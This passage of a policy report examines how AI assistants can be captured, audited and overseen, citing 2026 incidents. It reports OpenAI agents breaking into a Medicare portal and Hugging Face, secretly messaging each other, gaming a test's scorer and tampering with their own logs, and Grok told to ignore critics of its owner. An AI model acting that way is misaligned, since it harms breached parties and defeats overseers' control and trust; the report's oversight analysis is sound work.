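The company that provides the default can also decide which questions it answers. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows links to news stories instead. This is probably good for accuracy and publishers. But Google could change the policy for a single subject, and users would see only a differently arranged page.

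### Rules and contracts

China's government directly regulates AI assistants' answers. Its rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and it has followed its 2023 measures on generative AI with enforcement campaigns. Pan and Xu, cited by Yang and colleagues, compared nine Chinese and foreign models and attributed the Chinese models' evasive and inaccurate political answers to this regulation. Chinese developers can do little to resist, because the government can stop them from offering their products.

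The US government has used its buying power to influence AI models. In July 2025, as part of its campaign against "woke AI", the Trump administration announced that federal agencies should contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Unlike China's rules, this policy leaves companies free to offer the public whatever model they like. But maintaining a separate version for the government costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to adjust the model that everyone uses.

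Hungary's state advertising likewise rewarded friendly outlets without banning the others. The comparison is imperfect, because a government buying software may reasonably ask for it to be accurate and impartial. But that government will also judge whether answers about its own conduct are neutral.

### Why an altered answer is hard to notice

When China blocked Instagram, users there knew within hours that they had lost access. A change to an AI assistant's answers is harder to notice, because the assistant composes a new answer each time and the user has no earlier version to compare it with.

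Answers also vary when nobody has interfered. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites a test of three chatbots with questions based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the questions, asking again in a new chat changed how accurate the answer was.

Suppose an assistant mentions a safety investigation into its developer in 80% of its answers about the company, and a hidden change cuts this to 40%. A user who asks once and sees no mention of the investigation learns very little about whether the assistant has changed, because one user in five would have seen no mention before the change. Someone who asks 20 times would see 16 mentions on average before the change and eight after it. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing eight or fewer would be about one in 10,000.

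Few people ask a chatbot the same question 20 times, and many do not check its sources. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. About 9% used chatbots for news, so fewer than half of those users regularly click through, and people tend to overstate such habits in surveys.

Comparing answers with a neighbour may not reveal that someone has altered an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether assistants adapt to the political views a user reveals. After a conversation about abortion, Grok's answers on gun control mirrored the user's position on abortion, although she had said nothing about guns. None of the other systems tested did this. Two neighbours who receive different answers from Grok might attribute the difference to personalisation, sometimes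 correctly.

### Asking the same questions repeatedly

An outsider can still detect a change by asking an assistant the same questions at regular intervals and saving the answers. Vasilyev did this from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through the chat pages that ordinary users see. Twice a day, five versions of assistants from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms. The scores for the presidents' actions ran from −5 to +5.

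Two runs of the same assistant on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Against that background, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended. On six days it said August 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days.
- Mistral's chat page changed in the middle of the month, and the scores were different for the rest of it.
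- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor.

All three look like routine engineering, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to influence opinions about presidents. But they left little or no trace on the screen, so an ordinary user could not have known that a different system was answering.

Dai and colleagues built a more permanent monitor called AI Watchman, which gives models a fixed set of 3,121 Wikipedia pages every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The GPT-5 change came as Texas legislators were passing a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills, but the researchers could only speculate about a connection.

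These percentages can exaggerate the change, since the 20% for abortion represents only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check that abortion refusals had increased, the researchers ran several pages 100 times each through GPT-4.1, which had also begun to refuse more abortion pages. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, so a single run would miss that refusal about one time in four. The regular check had recorded no refusal for that page.

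More runs would solve that problem but would cost more. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly checks of two OpenAI models and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Running everything 100 times would raise the cost to more than $1 million.

The shift from refusing to reframing makes monitoring even harder. A program can find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". When Yang and colleagues tried such a search, it caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. Finding the rest of the slanted answers takes a person or another AI model that knows the subject, and the AI model may itself be slanted.

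Fixed questions also cover only what the auditor thought of in advance, so an audit that uses them would miss a new scandal that a developer hides. AI Watchman's questions are public, so a developer could leave those answers alone while changing others. AI Watchman also uses the API that companies provide for software developers, where answers may differ from those in the app. Vasilyev avoided this problem by using the chat pages, but started each session in a new temporary chat, which would not show how an assistant answers a user whose information it has stored.

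Auditors also need to start early, because they usually cannot question an old version of an assistant later. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok's political answers changed considerably between releases, and that an earlier release, Grok 3, had mostly declined to take a position. Researchers can no longer put new questions to Grok 3, so they can examine its past answers only if someone saved them at the time. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and question it again later, but the copy does not include the original service's search system or hidden instructions.

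### Rivals, low trust and other news

Competition is one good reason to think that a captured assistant would have a limited effect today. People who use AI weekly use about two systems on average, according to the notes on the nine-country survey. In Vasilyev's study, assistants asked on the same day disagreed about whether a president's action was good or bad in only 4.3% of comparisons. If one company tilted its answers on such a question, comparing them with its rivals' answers could reveal the tilt.

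That agreement does not show that the answers are right. All five versions gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. The assistants may agree because the evidence supports those scores, or because their developers used similar methods and much of the same training data. In the second case, asking another assistant would not provide an independent check, just as one successful Horizon prosecution was not independent evidence for the next. Vasilyev also chose the 40 actions with the help of Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, so any slant the model introduced would affect every comparison.

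Low trust in AI assistants also offers some protection, but it does little to protect the people who rely on them, because those who distrust assistants mostly avoid them already. Only 20% of people say they trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. But Simon reports that 72% of those who use AI for news trust the answers they get, as do 75% of those who use it to answer factual questions.

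The strongest counter-evidence is that people who get news from chatbots tend to read a lot of other news. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. Chatbot users who click through to a source are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they want to verify the news. These readers are among the most likely to notice that an assistant has left out a story they saw elsewhere, and to tell others.

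They are a less reliable safeguard for the much larger group who use assistants to look things up and may follow little news. In the survey, people who use AI for information also said that they now use news sites less, and search engines less still. If that continues, fewer of them will have another account to compare with the assistant's answer.

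## How the public learns what AI companies and their systems do, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can save an assistant's answers and compare them later, but they cannot do this with a model that a company is still testing, because the tests run on the company's own computers and the company keeps the records. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened in such tests, and what the public learned about them depended heavily on who else had evidence.

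### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI was researching medical spending. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little human direction. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. A minister tabled these documents in parliament in November at a senator's request.

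Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government appears to have noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a search of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and it was public by 24 September.

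The public learned of the breach about 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the government took the last 14. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026), but it accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In October its chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

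The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

Services Australia could test its own server, and by 15 September it had confirmed the weakness that OpenAI described. But only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and the record of what the agent did and why. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records and offered to supply supporting material. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked for details on 22 September. If OpenAI had not searched its old records and then sent the email, Australians might never have heard of the breach.

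### The break-in at Hugging Face

The search that turned up the Medicare breach followed a larger incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This time the victim knew of the breach before the company responsible did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

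The public learned of this attack within days, mainly because Hugging Face's servers held evidence of it. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July that included code and other evidence from its systems. OpenAI's account came four weeks later and was nearly all text.

Hugging Face had weaker evidence about the intruders' motive. The company thought they wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Checking this required reading the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly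 wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. About 700 agents took part after finding a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

OpenAI set important limits on this investigation. The researchers spent six days on its premises. The investigation covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers could not question the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. The researchers state that, unless they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

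METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers also disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Readers disagreed about how much such an inquiry is worth. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* refused to call it independent, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data after the first set proved inadequate. On the evidence published so far, OpenAI was more forthcoming about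 the period it had chosen than the Post Office had been with its outside accountants, Second Sight. But an inquiry into one period cannot show whether other periods were worse.

### What OpenAI told California

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, the same month. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

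The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third. Many of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that without the details, which the two sides are fighting over.

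California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

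The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The documents the lawsuit brings out may matter more than the penalties. Each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other under a judge's supervision, and some of it usually reaches the public through filings and the trial. The sub-postmasters got their fullest check on Horizon through this process, but only after years of litigation.

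### Examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report

Anthropic's risk report concerns the chance of harm rather than a particular incident. In it, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company had not intended. METR published a review of that argument on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

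METR had seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's staff knew this evidence first, and METR could check it only with Anthropic's permission. The public did not learn until October that the missing examples suggested weaker monitoring, and it still did not get the examples.

A company can have good reasons to withhold such material, since describing gaps in its monitoring might help someone exploit them. The public learned more from METR's review than it would have from a blacked-out page. Readers who trust METR can now think less of Anthropic's monitoring, but they cannot check whether METR judged the examples fairly.

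METR examined both OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's report, and there are few other reviewers to turn to. It needed the company's cooperation each time, so a failure at METR could weaken outside checks on several AI developers at once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a more regular system, in which companies log all such incidents and independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation.

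### Who receives incident reports

Three laws require, or will soon require, AI developers to report some incidents to a government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act puts a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

| Law | Reporting duty begins | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
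|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | New York State, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Annual reports from the new office |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No automatic publication of individual reports |

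SB 53 also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through records requests. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more candidly, but it also means voters must rely on officials to act on what companies report.

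These deadlines would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. They start when a company discovers an incident or determines that one occurred, so OpenAI could still have taken 54 days to find the breach. A 72-hour limit would then have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The report would have gone to state authorities in California or New York, not to the Australian government. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, although its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

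The breach probably did not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer counts if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to this second definition, since some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. But METR found that they did so to fool an automated scoring system and seldom seemed to be hiding from people, so lawyers could argue over whether it qualifies. Bonta brought his case under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

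President Trump's administration has sought to override state regulation of AI, and a federal law that did so could remove the reporting duties in both state laws.

### Protection for employees who speak out

Employees can report what their company chooses not to. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report such concerns anonymously within the company.

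This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the 80 incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law to the authorities. New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety. Neither SB 53 nor these general laws reliably protect someone who gives a company's internal documents to a newspaper.

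European law goes further. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to the authorities. It also protects people who go public under some conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report within a set period or when the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

Even strong whistleblower protection only helps if someone inside the company knows what happened. OpenAI's staff did not know that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. As companies hand more work to agents, fewer employees may see misconduct directly. Whistleblowers would then depend on the company's monitoring, as regulators do.

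### Investigating AI companies with their own products

People trying to understand these incidents may well use an AI company's product to do so. An Australian who asks ChatGPT about the Medicare breach is relying on a product of the company whose agent caused it. Journalists and officials have the same problem when they ask an assistant to summarise a technical report or draft questions for a hearing.

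In METR's well-documented investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the transcripts were too many and too long for three people to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. The investigation's model use cost $400,000. If all of that had gone on reading the 1,300 transcripts, it would have come to about $300 per transcript, and many newspapers could not afford the total.

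The reader agents sometimes described the agents they were reading about too leniently. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reader to check, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either reader had misled it on purpose. Even an unintentional mistake of this kind matters, because an investigator with a thousand other transcripts to read is likely to accept the summary.

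Without AI, three people could not have read the whole record and would have had to rely even more on OpenAI's own account. A model from another developer would at least have had no part in the incident. Commenters on LessWrong asked whether METR had been free to use one, and the report does not make this clear. A company may also be unwilling to let a rival's service process its confidential records.

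### Do assistants favour their makers?

The clearest evidence that an assistant can protect its maker is Grok's hidden instruction of February 2025 to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In November 2025, Grok also gave flattering answers that described him as fitter than the basketball star LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts. Such praise is easy to laugh at and probably misleads fewer people than leaving out a source does.

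Kran and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *DarkBench* (2025), which included checking whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google promoted their developers' products when users asked for comparisons. They concluded that some did. The models are now old, and recommending a developer's chatbot is very different from hiding a safety incident. Tests of how assistants describe their makers' misconduct are much rarer.

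Such a test is hard to design because a favorable answer from ChatGPT about OpenAI could reflect either bias or good conduct by OpenAI. Asking two assistants about both their makers helps separate these explanations. Suppose ChatGPT rates OpenAI's openness about incidents at 6 out of 10 and Anthropic's at 5, while Anthropic's assistant, Claude, gives OpenAI 4 and Anthropic 5. ChatGPT puts OpenAI one point ahead, while Claude puts it one point behind. The companies' conduct cannot explain that two-point difference, because both assistants rated the same conduct.

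The difference does not show which assistant is biased, and it might come from the sources each one looked up. An assistant from a third company could help settle this. But if every assistant were equally lenient toward AI companies in general, the comparison would show no difference.

### Hadshar's argument about public understanding

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argues that a loss of public understanding could help a few people gain extreme power through AI. She reasons that because this would be bad for nearly everyone, most people have an interest in working together to prevent it. Anyone seeking that much power therefore has reason to keep the public from understanding what is happening.

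She describes several ways this could happen. Companies and governments may develop AI in secret. Progress may become so fast that only those with the best systems can follow it. People may come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. Those with the best AI could also run persuasion campaigns tailored to individual politicians. In her fictional example, two AI companies want to merge, and most citizens' personal assistants run on one of the two companies' models. Citizens who ask their assistants about the merger hear persuasive arguments in its favour.

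Hadshar does not think loss of understanding would be enough by itself. She expects the danger to come from its combination with two other developments, in which a few people use AI to seize control of institutions or become rich enough to bypass them. She calls loss of understanding the least studied of the three. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if AI stopped improving today, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind.

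The events of 2026 support the early steps of her argument better than the later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both had evidence of their own failings that the public did not, and METR had to rely on a model from the company it was investigating. None of this shows that either company sought political power, and ordinary caution about lawsuits and trade secrets could explain most of what they withheld.

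One serious objection is that powerful people may win even when everyone understands what they are doing. Orbán, for example, kept winning elections although his hold on the media was widely known. AI could make public understanding even less of a check on power. In Weingast's model, joint resistance works because a ruler needs some citizens' support. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of officials, soldiers and taxpayers might survive even if every citizen opposed them. Hadshar accepts that strikes and uprisings would lose their force in such a world, and that the pressures towards concentration of power may be too strong to stop.

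This objection is strongest once the AI systems are in place. Until then, a would-be ruler needs voters, employees, investors and legislators, any of whom could refuse to help if they saw what their help was leading to. Public understanding is therefore most useful early, when the evidence is still ambiguous and people can most easily dismiss a warning as science fiction.

Another objection is that AI companies have good reasons to expose one another. Hadshar herself says that most powerful people stand to lose if a single group takes control, and counts this as a reason for hope. A company that revealed a rival's dangerous conduct might also win the rival's customers. The media outlets in Besley and Prat's model have a similar incentive to publish what the others suppress.

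The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because every outlet in their model already has proof of the wrongdoing, whereas AI companies seldom see inside one another's test environments. Hugging Face exposed the July attack because it was the victim, and it did not know at first who the attacker was. A competitor that has had incidents of its own may also fear that if it accuses a rival, investigators will ask to see its records. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

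Competition between AI companies could still protect the public if one of them tried to seize power, because its rivals would stand to lose far more than a few customers. It protects less well against practices that all the companies share, such as waiting weeks to report a breach.

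## What spare channels the oversight of AI would need

The public cannot count on rival AI companies to expose one another, so it needs channels that still work after a company or government has captured the main platforms and assistants. The specification, independence test and worked example below are original to this report. They draw on the cases from Horizon to Delhi, but the numbers are judgments that others might reasonably set higher or lower.

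### A minimum for each task

| Task | What must survive capture | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone outside the company or ministry holds evidence made at the time | Could an outsider prove the incident happened if the company denied it? |
| Checking | Two bodies that don't depend on the company's money or goodwill can examine the evidence, and at least one can compel missing records | Could they publish a finding the company disliked and still investigate next time? |
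| Preserving | Three complete copies exist under at least two countries' laws, and someone else holds a hash of them | Would the public still have a copy after a court order in one country? |
| Spreading | A quarter of adults can hear the news within two days without an assistant, a social network or an app store | Would a person who never went looking for the story hear it? |
| Acting together | People in each town know where and when to meet, and expect their neighbours to know too | Could a hundred strangers find one another with every phone dead? |

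Recording is the hardest of these for AI because the company often has the only log. The Hugging Face break-in was an exception, since Hugging Face's own servers held evidence of it.

Checking an AI company requires a body with legal powers, because a reviewer invited by the company can assess only what the company chooses to show. The figures for spreading information come from older cases. Western radio stations together reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in a week, and Chinese censors in 2011 usually removed a post within a day. Peru's Channel N reached far fewer people, and its story spread nationally only when the bribed channels broadcast it too.

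### Testing whether channels are independent

Two channels are independent if no single decision or failure can stop or alter both. Six questions find most of the links:

- Does the same person or company own them?
- Can one government give orders to both?
- Do they run on the same cloud, or need chips from the same supplier?
- Did their developers train them on much the same text?
- Do people reach them through the same app store or device?
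- Does the same budget or donor pay for them?

The answers can be used to list the channels that perform each task and find the smallest number of decisions that would stop or alter all of them. If that number is one, the task has no redundancy, however many channels it has. For the mesh apps in India's app stores, the number was one, since a single government could order Apple and Google to remove them all.

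Some suppliers can disrupt a channel faster than others. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes. A chip supplier usually can't switch off chips it has already sold, but it can weaken a channel over several years by refusing to sell more.

Shared training data makes several channels wrong in the same way but rarely stops one from working, so people are less likely to notice the failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent models would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

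A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent sources. If *k* sources are equally good and the correlation between any two sources' errors is *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), together they are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model in a forecasting test, which made ten copies worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much, because Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At a correlation of 0.78, three assistants are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78)).

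These numbers depend on what the researchers count as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree because the same questions are easy or hard for both. Forecasting also differs from reporting a documented scandal, where a good search tool can find the document. A fairer test for oversight would use questions with documented answers that a company or government would rather keep from the public. Until someone runs that test, a reporter who phones a witness is a safer second source than another AI assistant.

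### Open-weight models on people's own computers

A newsroom with its own copy of an open-weight model could search leaked files without showing them to an AI company, and could keep using the model if the developer shut down the public version. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier, though the lag may be longer in real work. For models of any size, it estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

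The largest models need much more equipment. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would require 44 cards, which would cost about $110,000. That is too much for a household, but 50 local newspapers could share the cards for $2,200 each.

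Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone who copies a model also copies any slant it has. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) found that an "uncensored" copy of a Chinese model still affirmed Beijing's position on Taiwan, and that a model from the American company Nvidia leaned the same way when asked in Simplified Chinese. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the question, but the result fits Waight and colleagues' evidence of state media in training data.

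A slant can also pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 inherited its political censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models, including open-weight ones, were more likely to refuse a request if it concerned China, especially if it involved bringing people together. This happened even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

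A Chinese model with a slant on Taiwan might still be a good assistant for reading an American company's incident records, because that slant does not obviously affect an account of a server break-in. An investigator can choose a model whose maker has no stake in the case, or run an American and a Chinese model on the same documents and read the passages where they disagree herself. Comparing models won't catch errors that both make, and no local model can supply records that the company has not released.

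### Apertus and other publicly funded models

Outsiders can inspect Apertus more closely than most open-weight models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published its training data and code as well as its parameters. Researchers can therefore search its data for state propaganda.

EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing investment at more than 10 million hours on graphics processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would be worth more than $20 million, before salaries. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside organisations that had used it.

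Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its journalists use the model to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament and find politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. This used to take days by hand. Apertus is well suited to this kind of checking because the transcripts are public and a journalist can look up each quotation before printing it.

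Apertus is much weaker than the leading models. An engineer at a company that uses it told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The digital agency Liip found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, was still worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to what the sources supported, which is a serious fault in a tool for checking claims. The model also needs a good search system. When a developer spoke to the Swiss IT company ti&m, Apertus's training data ended in spring 2024, so it could not have known about the incidents of 2026 without looking them up. In one of Liip's tests, Apertus gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system had not picked the latest source.

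A public model can also depend on the same infrastructure as private ones. Public AI, a non-profit that gives people access to Apertus and similar models, lists Amazon Web Services among its computing partners, so an Amazon outage could affect both its service and commercial assistants. Organisations can avoid this by running Apertus on their own machines, as Bajour does.

Governments could capture a public model through its budget or its managers, as Hungary's government captured public broadcasting. Publishing the model's data and code makes a hidden slant easier to find, and anyone can keep an earlier version. But a government that disliked the model could stop paying for new versions, and the model would soon be out of date. Several countries could share the cost to reduce this risk. Current AI, a partnership founded at a Paris summit in 2025, wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years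 for a public alternative to commercial AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. So far it has an experimental chatbot, built on Apertus in seven weeks.

### Misuse of open models

Local copies of a model are protected from capture because the developer does not control them, but this also means the developer cannot recall them if it discovers after release that the model is dangerous. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, notes that models like Apertus could help people defend against cyberattacks but could also help criminals carry them out.

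Oversight does not need the most dangerous models, however. Searching transcripts and comparing two versions of a report require much less skill than hacking into a hospital's computers. A government could therefore delay the release of models with serious hacking or biological abilities and leave investigators with useful older ones. This compromise works less well when the evidence is complicated. METR's researchers used a recent OpenAI model for much of their reading in the Hugging Face case, and an older one might have missed more. Universities and public libraries in several countries could hold stronger models for approved investigators. The people who approved investigators would control access, so no single government should appoint all of those people.

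### Rules for the assistants people already use

Most people will probably keep using the assistant that came with their phone or search engine, so it is worth making that assistant harder to capture. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Services with this status must assess the risks they pose to public debate, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives a compliance deadline of January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

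Britain has gone further on disclosing sources. Its competition regulator, the CMA, requires Google to credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated search results and to let them keep their content out of those results. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* dates this rule to 3 June 2026, and Digital Watch's *UK CMA targets AI search content use in new Google conduct requirements* reports that Google has up to nine months to comply.

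The rule can help even if few users follow such links, because a monitor can record the links every day and notice when a newspaper disappears from answers about a minister. One reporter who follows a link can also tell everyone else what they find. The opt-out may do more harm than the low use of links if independent papers use it and state-owned outlets do not.

Rules that require companies to offer users a choice have a poor record. KGI (2026), a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine, had not been enough on their own to change European markets. Google objected that showing the screens every year would annoy people and proposed a permanent switch in the device's settings. A switch would help people who already distrust the default assistant, but it would do little for those who don't know that its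 answers have changed. Free VPN access similarly did little for Beijing students until something led them to try the blocked news.

Interoperability rules make it easier for new assistants to compete. Search Engine Journal reports that under a July 2026 EU decision, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data. That may produce more assistants with different owners, but a regulator that counted only companies would overlook any shared reliance on Google's data. If all the assistants rely on it, a page missing from the data could be missing from all of their answers.

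### Monitoring answers and sharing incident reports

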